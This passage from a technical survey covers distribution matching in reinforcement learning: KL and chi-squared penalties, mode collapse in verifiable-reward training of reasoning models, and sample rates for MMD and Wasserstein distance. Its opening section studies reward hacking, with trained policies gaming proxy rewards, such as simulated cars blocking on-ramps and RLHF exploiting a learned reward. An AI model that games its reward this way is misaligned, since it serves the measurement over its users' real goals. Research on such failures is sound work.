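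They assume a proxy reward that has a correlation ρ with the true reward on the reference policy's state-action pairs. Let $\tilde G$ be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy and $G$ its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations. Then

$$G\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\Big(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The proof subtracts ρ times the standardized true reward from the standardized proxy, leaving a residual with variance $1-\rho^2$ under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in the occupancy measure can move the residual's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence. KL divergence gives no such bound, which is why the heavy-tailed example could gain 15 with almost no KL divergence.

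With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the same proxy gain does not guarantee any true gain. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty in a broad class based on action probabilities can give such a guarantee.

They tested the penalties in five environments where training on the proxy alone goes wrong. In the traffic simulator, for example, the proxy is average speed, and the trained cars block the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving freely. In the glucose simulator, the proxy gives more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

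| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
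| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | n/a |

(In RLHF with single replies, penalizing occupancy and penalizing actions are the same thing.)

The evidence for penalizing occupancy is stronger than the evidence for using chi-squared instead of KL. On glucose, a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9, almost as good as chi-squared, and on the pandemic task the best result came from a KL penalty on the states visited. In RLHF, the 0.13 difference between chi-squared and KL is smaller than the variation between KL runs. Each figure also uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer with only the proxy couldn't identify.

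The occupancy penalty is harder to compute because it has no closed form. Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator, as in GAIL, to estimate the log of the probability ratio, and then exponentiate it. An error of 1 in that estimate changes the penalty by a factor of 2.7, and the estimate is likely to be worst for the rare states that matter most, because the reference policy supplies few examples of them. The guarantee can also be too conservative to certify any improvement in some environments where a better policy exists.

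An occupancy penalty also misses the same failures as occupancy matching. On the ten-step machine, the penalty would be zero for the learner that repeats one action for the whole run and breaks the machine half the time. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a proxy.

### Chi-squared for preference data

For single replies, chi-squared regularization can be much simpler. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to people's choices directly, treating $\beta\log(\pi/a)$ as the reward. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace the log ratio with

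$$\frac{\pi(x)}{a(x)}+\log\frac{\pi(x)}{a(x)}.$$

Their method, χPO, combines this one-line change with clipping of extreme values. It corresponds to a penalty equal to the sum of chi-squared and KL divergence. If rewards span a range $R$, the optimum under this penalty makes no output more than $1+R/\beta$ times as likely as it was under the reference model, while under KL alone the factor can be about $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the limit is 21 under the combined penalty, while the factor can reach about 485 million under KL alone.

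An example adapted from theirs shows how adding the chi-squared penalty helps. The reference model gives a decent reply, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare replies each have a probability of 1 in 2,000, and one is worth 1 and the other 0. Every other reply is worth 0. In about 14% of datasets with 1,000 comparisons, neither rare reply appears, so the data can't show which is better. If the fitted reward swaps their values, the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone, with β = 0.05, gives the worthless rare reply 96% of the time. With the chi-squared penalty added, that reply appears at most about 1% of the time.

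Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's shortfall against any comparison policy $\pi^*$ is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C=\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(x)}{a(x)}\right],$$

for $n$ comparisons and a suitable β, leaving out factors that depend on the range of rewards. $C$ is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence as defined earlier. Competing with a policy that gives a one-in-a-million output 10% of the time would thus take about 10,000 times as much data as competing with the reference model. For DPO, the corresponding number depends on the worst-covered policy in the whole class, even if the comparison policy is well covered.

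The guarantee assumes that the model can represent the optimum and that people's choices follow the formula used to fit reward models. The omitted factors grow exponentially with the range of rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that, under more general preferences, no method can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy.

χPO was tested on summarizing posts, using a model with one billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each method's summaries to baseline summaries.

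| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is far more forgiving of a weak penalty or too much training. But the same β means a stronger penalty in χPO, which kept its policy closer to the reference model, so the rows don't compare equal constraints. At each method's best setting, the difference is 0.7 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

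## Reasoning and coding models: higher accuracy, altered distribution

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives an output a reward of 1 if it passes an automatic check, such as a unit test for code, and 0 if it fails. A model's expected return is therefore its accuracy.

A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, often eight, and each solution gets an advantage,

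$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

If two of the eight solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training raises the probability of solutions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

### Same accuracy, different spread

A correctness reward depends only on the total probability of correct answers. If a problem has two valid solutions, a model that always gives the first has the same expected reward as one that gives each half the time. The reward therefore did nothing to stop the mix of languages from drifting when Kulkarni and colleagues trained on correctness alone.

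Accuracy also doesn't show how success is spread over problems. Two models can both be 50% accurate if one solves every problem half the time and the other always solves half the problems and never the rest. With 16 attempts per problem, the first solves nearly all of them and the second still solves half. Researchers call the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts *pass@k*. Pass@k matters to anyone who can sample many solutions and keep one that works, and also during training, which can only reinforce solutions that the model writes.

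In *mode collapse*, a policy concentrates on one or a few of the outputs it should spread over. Researchers often see it in RLVR but disagree about the cause.

### A target that is already concentrated

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a KL penalty often doesn't help, because the policy that maximizes the penalized reward is itself concentrated. They take the formula for that policy and compare two outputs, which cancels the normalizing constant:

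$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{a(y_1)}{a(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 4%, and wrong answers 36%. Both correct answers earn a reward of 1, so the last term is zero and A stays 15 times as likely as B for every β. The penalty strength β changes only how probability is split between correct and wrong answers. With β = 1, the optimum is 78% A, 5% B and 17% wrong. As β falls toward zero, the optimum approaches 94% A and 6% B.

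Unequal rewards have a much larger effect. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of about $10^{43}$. A bonus of 0.0027 for B would cancel A's 15-to-1 advantage, so tiny errors in a graded reward can determine which answer remains likely.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues instead that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every output the reference model can produce. Those probabilities are nonzero, but they can be so small, such as $10^{-43}$, that nobody will ever sample the output.

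*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the expected-return objective, which a KL penalty counteracts but does not change. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability. In the example above, B's reward becomes 25 and A's about 1.7, so training raises B's probability until the two outcomes are equally likely.

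### Does the direction of KL matter?

Textbooks call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this distinction applies when the policy can't represent the target, as when a single bell curve has to fit two peaks. If a flexible model perfectly matches a target that gives B 6%, it also gives B 6%, whichever divergence training minimizes.

Reversing the penalty on the reference model, to $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,\pi)$, changes the target itself. The optimum becomes

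$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,a(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Answers with equal rewards still get equal multipliers, so A remains 15 times as likely as B.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested ordinary training on the model Qwen2.5-3B, using a prompt that asked for a random choice between 1 and 2. Correctly formatted answers earned a reward of 1, whichever number they gave. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, the model ended up giving only one number in all but one run, usually 1, which it had favored from the start.

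Ordinary training therefore does produce collapsed policies, but the target explains only part of this result. With equal rewards, the target keeps the reference model's ratio, so both numbers remain possible and the less likely one stays less likely. The runs that settled on 2 had moved away from the target.

Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the target itself is even. It picks the good output $z$ that the reference model finds most likely, and gives every other good output $y$ a reward of

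$$r(z)+\beta\big[\log a(z)-\log a(y)\big].$$

With MARA, many runs gave 1 and 2 about equally often. On creative chat prompts, a small Qwen3 model trained with MARA averaged 4.1 to 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 for standard methods. A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning still fell from 0.220 before training to between 0.186 and 0.193, about the same as with the standard methods.

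MARA depends heavily on the reward being accurate, because its target makes all good outputs equally likely, however rare they were under the reference model. If a checker wrongly passes a one-in-a-million output, the target makes that output as likely as the best correct one.

### FlowRL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, train a model to match a distribution shaped by the reward. In its basic form, the loss for an output $x$ is

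$$\big(\log Z+\log\pi(x)-\beta\,r(x)-\log a(x)\big)^2,$$

where a small network learns the normalizing constant $Z$. The loss is zero when $\pi(x)=a(x)e^{\beta r(x)}/Z$. This is the optimum under a KL penalty again, except that β here is the inverse of the penalty strength. Zhu and colleagues show that the loss has the same average gradient as reverse KL.

The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of FlowRL with that of GRPO and of PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate advantages. The math figures are averages over six benchmarks.

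| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | PPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 23.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, math | 22.7 | 38.3 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, LiveCodeBench | 30.7 | 32.8 | 35.1 | 37.4 |
| Same model and test, pass@16 | 49.5 | 52.3 | 54.5 | 56.3 |

FlowRL scored lower than GRPO on one math benchmark, AMC 2023, by 10 percentage points with the smaller model and 3 with the larger. It also relies on a correction for solutions that an earlier version of the model generated. Without this correction, the smaller model's average fell to 26.7%, below every baseline.

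Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate how varied each model's solutions to competition problems were, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO. On LiveCodeBench, however, FlowRL's lead over PPO shrank from 2.3 points for single attempts to 1.8 for pass@16. We would expect the lead to grow with more attempts if the extra variety were helping to solve new problems.

### Distribution matching within a group

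Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute mode collapse to reverse KL. They argue that reward maximization is the limit of a reverse KL objective whose target shrinks to the highest-reward solution, so training reinforces the first good solution it finds. Forward KL would penalize a policy for leaving out any good solution, but it requires samples from the target distribution, which are unavailable.

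Their method, DMPO, builds a small target from each group of sampled solutions instead. Solution $i$ gets the share

$$p_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}.$$

DMPO computes the policy's shares in the same way, using each solution's average log probability per token in place of $r_i/\alpha$. It adds the squared differences between the two sets of shares to GRPO's loss. Li and colleagues chose squared differences over forward KL because the gradient of forward KL can become huge.

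The main tests use ten optimization problems, such as finding a short tour through all the cities on a map. A tour can be valid but much longer than necessary, so the tests also score its quality relative to a standard solver's answer.

| Model and test | GRPO | FlowRL | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average math accuracy | 42.5% | 40.2% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, problems with pictures, valid answers | 55.7% | 58.6% | 61.9% |
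| Same model and problems, quality | 38.4% | 38.9% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, problems in text, quality | 40.1% | n/a | 43.9% |

DMPO wasn't best on every measure. On graph-covering problems, its quality score was 22.1%, lower than 26.2% for FlowRL and 27.7% for GSPO, a variant of GRPO. Each training step also took 125 seconds, compared with 109 for GRPO.

Li and colleagues infer the diversity of solutions from how much repeated attempts help. With 16 attempts, quality reached 58.3% for DMPO and 51.9% for GRPO, which suggests that DMPO's solutions varied more in useful ways. But DMPO's policy had lower entropy than GRPO's, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that DMPO preserves more spread. Its target is also quite concentrated. At the α of 1/15 they used, a solution whose reward is 0.2 higher gets 20 times the probability.

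Averaging log probabilities per token also weakens the match. If a 100-token solution and a 200-token one both have an average log probability of −0.1 per token, DMPO treats them as equally likely, although the shorter one is about 22,000 times as likely. FlowRL's full loss also divides log probabilities by length, so it has a similar problem.

The results don't isolate reverse KL as the cause. On the problems with pictures, using only the matching term gave a quality score of 38.5%, and replacing squared differences with Jensen–Shannon divergence gave 38.6%. Both scores are about the same as GRPO's. All the runs also had a KL penalty of zero, so they don't test the penalized objective that GX-Chen and colleagues analyzed.

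FlowRL doesn't easily fit this account either, since it minimizes reverse KL but its outputs seemed more varied than GRPO's in its developers' tests. Li and colleagues found it less accurate than GRPO on math, while Zhu and colleagues found it more accurate. The two teams used different models and training data, and each team's own method did best in its own tests.

In *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) accept that reverse KL has the right optimum in theory. They train with forward KL instead because they expect reverse KL to favor the dominant mode in practice.

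### Collapse from sampling noise

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, describe RLVR as forward KL. Let ρ be the model's accuracy and $\pi^+$ its own distribution restricted to correct answers. Every correct answer is $1/\rho$ times as likely under $\pi^+$ as under π, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\,\|\,\pi)=\log\frac1\rho.$$

Minimizing this divergence maximizes the log of the accuracy, and ordinary RLVR is a first-order approximation to that. The same training is therefore reverse KL toward one target and forward KL toward another, so calling it forward or reverse KL doesn't by itself explain why it collapses.

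The direction of the KL divergence can still affect whether training reaches a target. Huang and colleagues trained small models to imitate a teacher using either forward or reverse KL. Reverse KL did slightly better when the teacher was close to the student. With a much stronger teacher, forward KL raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on three math benchmarks from 15.3% to 47.5%, while reverse KL lowered it to 3.2%. Both divergences have the same optimum, so the difference came from training. Another student with the same strong teacher did well with either divergence. Each result comes from a single random seed.

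Under an ideal RLVR update, the probabilities of all correct answers to a problem grow by the same factor, so A stays 15 times as likely as B. Real updates rely on a few samples, and the sampling noise builds up. To isolate this effect, Huang and colleagues studied a model that trains repeatedly on its own outputs, where every output receives a reward of 1. The updates average to zero, but entropy still tends to fall. Suppose two answers start at 50% each, and a noisy step moves the split to 60/40 or 40/60 with equal chances. The average probability of each answer is still 50%, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in either case.

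Expected entropy provably falls at every step where entropy is a concave function of the model's parameters along the possible updates. This holds even if every output gets a reward of −1. In the experiment with that reward, entropy tended to rise on individual steps, but the occasional falls were large.

Noise could explain GX-Chen and colleagues' runs with 1 and 2. If the split drifts at random until one number disappears, training should end on each number about as often as the reference model produced it, so mostly on 1 and sometimes on 2. GX-Chen and colleagues didn't test this. But Huang and colleagues found that subtracting a baseline from the reward, which reduces noise, slowed the loss of entropy while training reached a similar reward.

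Falling entropy doesn't always mean that correct answers have become less varied. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the entropies of the correct and wrong answers, the total is

$$H=h(\rho)+\rho H^++(1-\rho)H^-,$$

where $h(\rho)$ is at most 0.69. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Suppose the figures are 300 and 100. Raising accuracy from 25% to 75% then lowers total entropy from about 250 to 150, even if the correct answers stay exactly as varied as before.

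### Conditional KL

An ordinary KL penalty penalizes gains in accuracy as well as losses of variety. Huang and colleagues' *conditional KL* penalizes only changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\,\|\,a^+)$, where $\pi^+$ and $a^+$ are the policy and the reference model restricted to correct answers. To estimate it, they take $\log(\pi/a)$ for each correct answer in a group and subtract the average over the correct answers, and they apply no penalty to wrong answers.

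In the example with answers A and B, raising accuracy from 64% to 100% while keeping the 15-to-1 ratio gives an ordinary KL divergence of 0.45 and a conditional KL of zero. But dropping B altogether raises the conditional KL only to 0.065, so the penalty protects rare correct answers weakly. It also depends on those answers being sampled. Huang and colleagues sampled four solutions per problem, and at the 15-to-1 ratio, B is missing from 77% of groups in which all four are correct.

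They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on the MATH dataset of competition problems and compared the two penalties. Their plots show that conditional KL with a strength of 1 preserved the entropy of correct answers about as well as ordinary KL with a strength of 0.3, and gave consistently higher accuracy over 20 passes through the data. Conditional KL also had better pass@k on MATH500 and two harder sets of problems. However, training with no penalty gave higher accuracy than conditional KL on problems similar to the training set, although it collapsed severely on the hardest set. These runs used one seed each, so small differences mean little.

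### Matching the features of real text

RLVR can change a model in ways that accuracy and pass@k don't reveal. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) also measured how well models still predict real text after training. They proposed energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), which needs no checker. EBFT returns to matching feature expectations, but takes the features from inside a language model.

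A frozen copy of the model reads a text, and its internal activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth become the features φ. For each context $c$, EBFT compares the average features of the model's continuations with those of real continuations:

$$L=\mathbb E_c\Big\|\mathbb E_{\hat y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid c)}[\phi(c,\hat y)]-\mathbb E_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid c)}[\phi(c,y)]\Big\|^2.$$

The data usually contain only one real continuation $y$ per context. Using its features in place of their average adds a constant to the loss but leaves the gradient the same on average. EBFT then minimizes the loss by reinforcement learning. Leaving out $c$, the reward for a sampled continuation $\hat y$ is

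$$2\,\phi(\hat y)\cdot\phi(y)\;-\;2\,\phi(\hat y)\cdot\mathbb E_{\tilde y\sim\pi}[\phi(\tilde y)].$$

The first part, the alignment term, is large when the sample resembles the real text. The diversity term subtracts the sample's resemblance to the model's other samples. Suppose real text continues with X or Y equally often, but the model writes X 80% of the time. If each continuation has its own feature, the alignment term averages 1 for both. The diversity term is 1.6 for X and 0.4 for Y, so the rewards are −0.6 and 0.6. Training therefore raises the probability of Y until the split is even.

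Jelassi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 programming questions with solutions. The table gives the best results for each method, so the figures in a row may come from different runs. Cross-entropy is the average log loss per token on held-out solutions. Lower is better for both losses.

| Method | Cross-entropy | Feature-matching loss | Accuracy, most likely answer | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
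| Before training | 0.338 | 0.361 | 48.4% | 71.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.289 | 0.315 | 48.3% | 72.8% |
| RLVR | 0.774 | 0.442 | 53.5% | 75.2% |
| EBFT | 0.207 | 0.258 | 54.8% | 77.1% |

RLVR raised accuracy by five percentage points but more than doubled the cross-entropy. The typical probability the model gave to the next token of a real solution fell from 71% to 46%. EBFT improved all four measures. It even reached a lower cross-entropy than supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes cross-entropy directly.

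RLVR's pass@16 also rose, so this experiment shows a changed distribution but not mode collapse. A higher cross-entropy can simply mean the model writes correct code in another style. But some of RLVR's changes were plainly bad. Its programs sometimes called functions they never defined, and its translations sometimes ran on into lists of other languages. When training started from a supervised model, RLVR still had the best single-attempt accuracy with random sampling, 52.9% against EBFT's 51.0%.

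### How rich must the features be?

Jelassi and colleagues say that, with sufficiently expressive features, a model can't minimize the loss by matching some statistics while diverging elsewhere. For this to hold, matching the average features must force the whole distribution to match. They only hypothesize that their features come close to meeting this condition.

A small example shows how the condition can fail. Suppose four continuations have the features (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Real text contains only the first two, equally often, and a model produces only the last two, equally often. The average feature vector is (0, 0) in both cases, so the loss is zero and the reward provides no signal to change the model, even though it never produces a continuation found in the real text.

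The same thing can happen whenever real text has more than $d+1$ possible continuations but only $d$ features. Ten plausible tokens at each of eight positions give 100 million continuations, while the features number in the thousands, so the condition can't hold exactly for ordinary text. It can hold for a context with only one real continuation, because each layer's features form a vector of length 1. An average of such vectors has length 1 only if they are all the same, so differences between samples can't cancel out.

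This proves that bad matches are possible, but the trained models don't seem to be examples. EBFT can also include the ordinary log loss, which would be infinite in the four-continuation example. Even without it, cross-entropy on the coding task fell to about 0.25, lower than with supervised fine-tuning. Taking the features from a model with seven billion parameters made little difference, and taking them from a network with random weights made results only modestly worse. Neither test measures how nearly the features determine the distribution.

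EBFT is slower per update than supervised fine-tuning, and Jelassi and colleagues have tested it only on models with up to seven billion parameters. During training, the models generated only eight tokens at a time, although the feature match also improved for longer texts.

They also trained models on raw code from GitHub, where RLVR can't work because there is nothing to check. The models trained with EBFT and supervised fine-tuning had nearly equal cross-entropy (0.499 and 0.501) and feature-matching loss (0.320 and 0.321), but the EBFT model solved 54.8% of test problems and the supervised fine-tuning model solved 50.4%.

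## What stronger matching costs across the cases

In every case so far, a stronger criterion would exclude at least some of the bad matches, but each of these criteria has a drawback.

| Case | What was matched | What stayed free | Bad match: proved or observed? | Stronger criterion | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driver, taxi routes | Averages of listed features | Unlisted features, timing, combinations | Proved; learners in grid tests often avoided it | A separate term for every road | 360 million parameters |
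| Behavior cloning | The expert's actions in recorded states | Actions in states the expert never reached | Proved and observed | The expert's actions in the learner's own states | An expert who answers queries |
| Adversarial imitation | State-action visits, as far as the discriminator can tell | The worst runs | Proved for near matches; in training, averages mostly fell short too | The tail (CVaR) as well | 100 demonstrations instead of at most 25 |
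| Return distributions | Expected return or occupancy measure | How returns vary between runs | Proved; small errors in simulations | The whole return distribution | A known reward and a policy with memory |
| Several agents | Behavior when everyone obeys | Advice after someone deviates | Proved and observed | A small regret gap or Nash gap | Queries wherever deviations lead |
| Target-seeking agents | A chosen average return | Variation between runs, anything unmeasured | Proved only | Low variance, limits on named events | A correct model and a list of harms |
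| Shares of outputs | The share of texts in a category | Combinations of categories, variety | Proved for combinations; observed for variety | The target closest to the reference model | Fewer texts that meet the constraint |
| KL penalty | A small average log ratio | Large increases in rare outputs | Proved and observed | A chi-squared penalty, or a cap on each output | Less reward, harder estimation |
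| Reasoning models | Accuracy | Which correct answers appear | Proved and observed | A distribution over answers, or features of real text | Slower training |

Most of these drawbacks are specific to one case. A more general one comes from sampling, because a learner usually has to estimate what it is matching from a limited number of examples.

### How fast the estimates improve

Suppose each of $n$ independent runs gives one outcome $x$, which may be a single number or a list of $d$ numbers. Many ways of comparing two distributions $P$ and $Q$ have the form

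$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb E_P[f(x)]-\mathbb E_Q[f(x)]\big|,$$

the largest difference in averages that any function in a class $\mathcal F$ can find. A larger class can detect more differences but usually takes more data to estimate. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, bound the estimation error for any bounded class and compare several common ones.

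The smallest useful class is a fixed list of $k$ features. If each lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts all $k$ sample averages within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true ones with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 15 features, 95% confidence and an error of 0.05, that takes about 1,280 runs. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. A longer list costs little, since 1,500 features would need only about 2,200 runs for the same error.

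*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, uses a much larger class. It starts from a kernel $\kappa(x,y)$, a function that measures how similar two outcomes are, and compares similarity within each distribution with similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[\kappa(x,x')]+\mathbb E[\kappa(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E[\kappa(x,y)],$$

where $x,x'$ are independent draws from $P$ and $y,y'$ from $Q$. This is still moment matching, but the kernel can stand for infinitely many features. If $\kappa(x,x)=1$, the squared MMD between a sample and its source averages at most $1/n$. With 10,000 samples the typical error is therefore at most 0.01, whether $x$ has one coordinate or a thousand.

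Wasserstein distance corresponds to the class of all functions that change no faster than distance does. For data that fill $d$ dimensions, with $d$ above 2, the error with $n$ samples shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$. Weed and Bach (2017) explain in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* that this rate is exact. Halving the error therefore takes $2^d$ times as much data, or 1,024 times as much when $d=10$.

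The rate is slow because $n$ points can't be close to everything in a large space. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a million points leave at least half the volume more than 0.21 from the nearest point. Turning the sample into the uniform distribution therefore means moving at least half the probability more than 0.21, so the Wasserstein distance between them is more than 0.1. Replacing the raw sample with a better estimate doesn't avoid the problem in general, because the lower bounds in *Minimax Rates of Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018) apply to every estimator.

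| What is compared | Error with $n$ samples | Data to halve it, $d=1$ | Data to halve it, $d=10$ | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ fixed averages | $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ | 4 times | 4 times | Averaging |
| MMD | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times | 4 times | A sum over pairs of samples |
| Wasserstein distance | $n^{-1/2}$ for $d=1$, $n^{-1/d}$ for $d>2$ | 4 times | 1,024 times | A linear program |

This explains why Lazzati and Metelli needed so few demonstrations to match a return distribution in Wasserstein distance when the dynamics were known. A return is a single number, so $d=1$. They believe their $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate can't be improved. Matching the joint distribution of ten separate scores would be subject to the ten-dimensional rate.

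Weed and Bach show that how fast the error falls as the sample grows depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, so high-dimensional data can be easier to match than their number of coordinates suggests. A walking robot may have dozens of joint angles and speeds, but if it repeats nearly the same stride, these readings lie close to a one-dimensional curve. The rate can also change with the sample size. If the data form a few tight clusters, the error falls quickly until it is about the size of a cluster, then more slowly.

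Total variation distance between continuous distributions can't be estimated by comparing samples directly, which is a worse problem than a slow rate. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) points out that two such samples almost never share a point, so the distance between them is at its maximum even when both come from the same distribution. The distance can be estimated for returns in a finite environment, but Lazzati and Metelli's lower bound shows that this can take exponentially many demonstrations.

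### Kernels that determine the distribution

A kernel is *characteristic* if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The simplest kernel, the product $xy$, isn't characteristic, because its MMD is the difference in means. The kernel $(1+xy)^2$ also compares the averages of $x^2$, but not the averages of $x^3$.

For kernels that depend only on $x-y$, Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, give an exact condition. Such a kernel defines a weight $s(\omega)$ for every frequency ω, and

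$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\int s(\omega)\,\big|\mathbb E_P[e^{i\omega\cdot x}]-\mathbb E_Q[e^{i\omega\cdot y}]\big|^2\,d\omega .$$

The terms inside the bars are averages of waves, and the averages of all waves together determine a distribution. If the kernel gives no weight to some range of frequencies, two distributions can differ there without affecting MMD. A bounded, continuous kernel of this type is characteristic exactly when it gives weight to every range of frequencies. The Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2b^2}$ meets this condition. Its bandwidth $b$ sets how far apart two outcomes can be and still count as similar.

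A Gaussian kernel would have detected the mismatch in the four-continuation example from the discussion of energy-based fine-tuning, where real text and the model's text had the same average features but no continuation in common. With $b=1$, similarity averages 0.57 within each pair of continuations and 0.37 between the two pairs, so the squared MMD is 0.40 instead of zero.

### A fast rate for a very small distance

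MMD's fast rate describes how quickly an estimate approaches the true MMD. But the true MMD can be close to zero for clearly different distributions, and sampling noise then hides that small value. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues prove that such pairs exist at any MMD above zero, however small, and construct them to differ at high frequencies.

A characteristic kernel covers every feature, but it can be far worse at detecting a particular difference than a list of features that happens to include the right one. For example, multiplying the density of a standard bell curve by $1+\sin(2\pi x)$ adds ripples one unit apart. The total variation distance between the plain and rippled curves is 0.32, but with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 the squared MMD is only about $6\times10^{-7}$. It would take over a million samples from each curve to distinguish this difference from sampling noise.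 Someone who knew to measure the average of $\sin(2\pi x)$ could detect its change from 0 to 0.5 with 50 samples.

High dimension can shrink MMD even without ripples. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, consider two bell curves in $d$ dimensions whose means differ by 1 in a single coordinate. The KL divergence between them is 0.5 in any dimension, so the difference doesn't get smaller as $d$ grows. The table applies their formula.

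| Dimensions | KL divergence | Squared MMD, $b=\sqrt d$ | Squared MMD, $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.0013 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.0036 | $4\times10^{-25}$ |

The common rule of setting the bandwidth to the median distance between samples usually gives a value near $\sqrt d$. That is about the best choice here, but Reddi and colleagues found that the same rule makes MMD exponentially small for another family of distributions. They also explain why kernel tests looked unaffected by dimension in some earlier experiments, which moved the mean in every coordinate and so pushed the two distributions further apart as $d$ rose.

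In *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, Yan and Zhang (2022) work out which differences a kernel test can detect when the number of dimensions $d$ is large. If the number of samples grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$, the test detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. It would miss a learner that drives fast only in the rain when the expert drives fast only in dry weather, if speed and rain each have the same mean and variance for both drivers. If all means and covariances agree, the sample has to grow at least as fast as $d^{3/2}$ for the test to detect the remaining differences. If the first four moments agree, it has to grow at least as fast as $d^{7/2}$, so ten times as many dimensions requires at least 3,000 times as much data. These results assume that each outcome is a linear mixture of independent parts, which real trajectories may not be.

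Combining kernels helps somewhat. In simulations from *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023), tests with several kernels lost power as dimension rose, but more slowly than tests with one kernel. The review *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) lists the behavior of these methods in high dimensions as a topic for further research.

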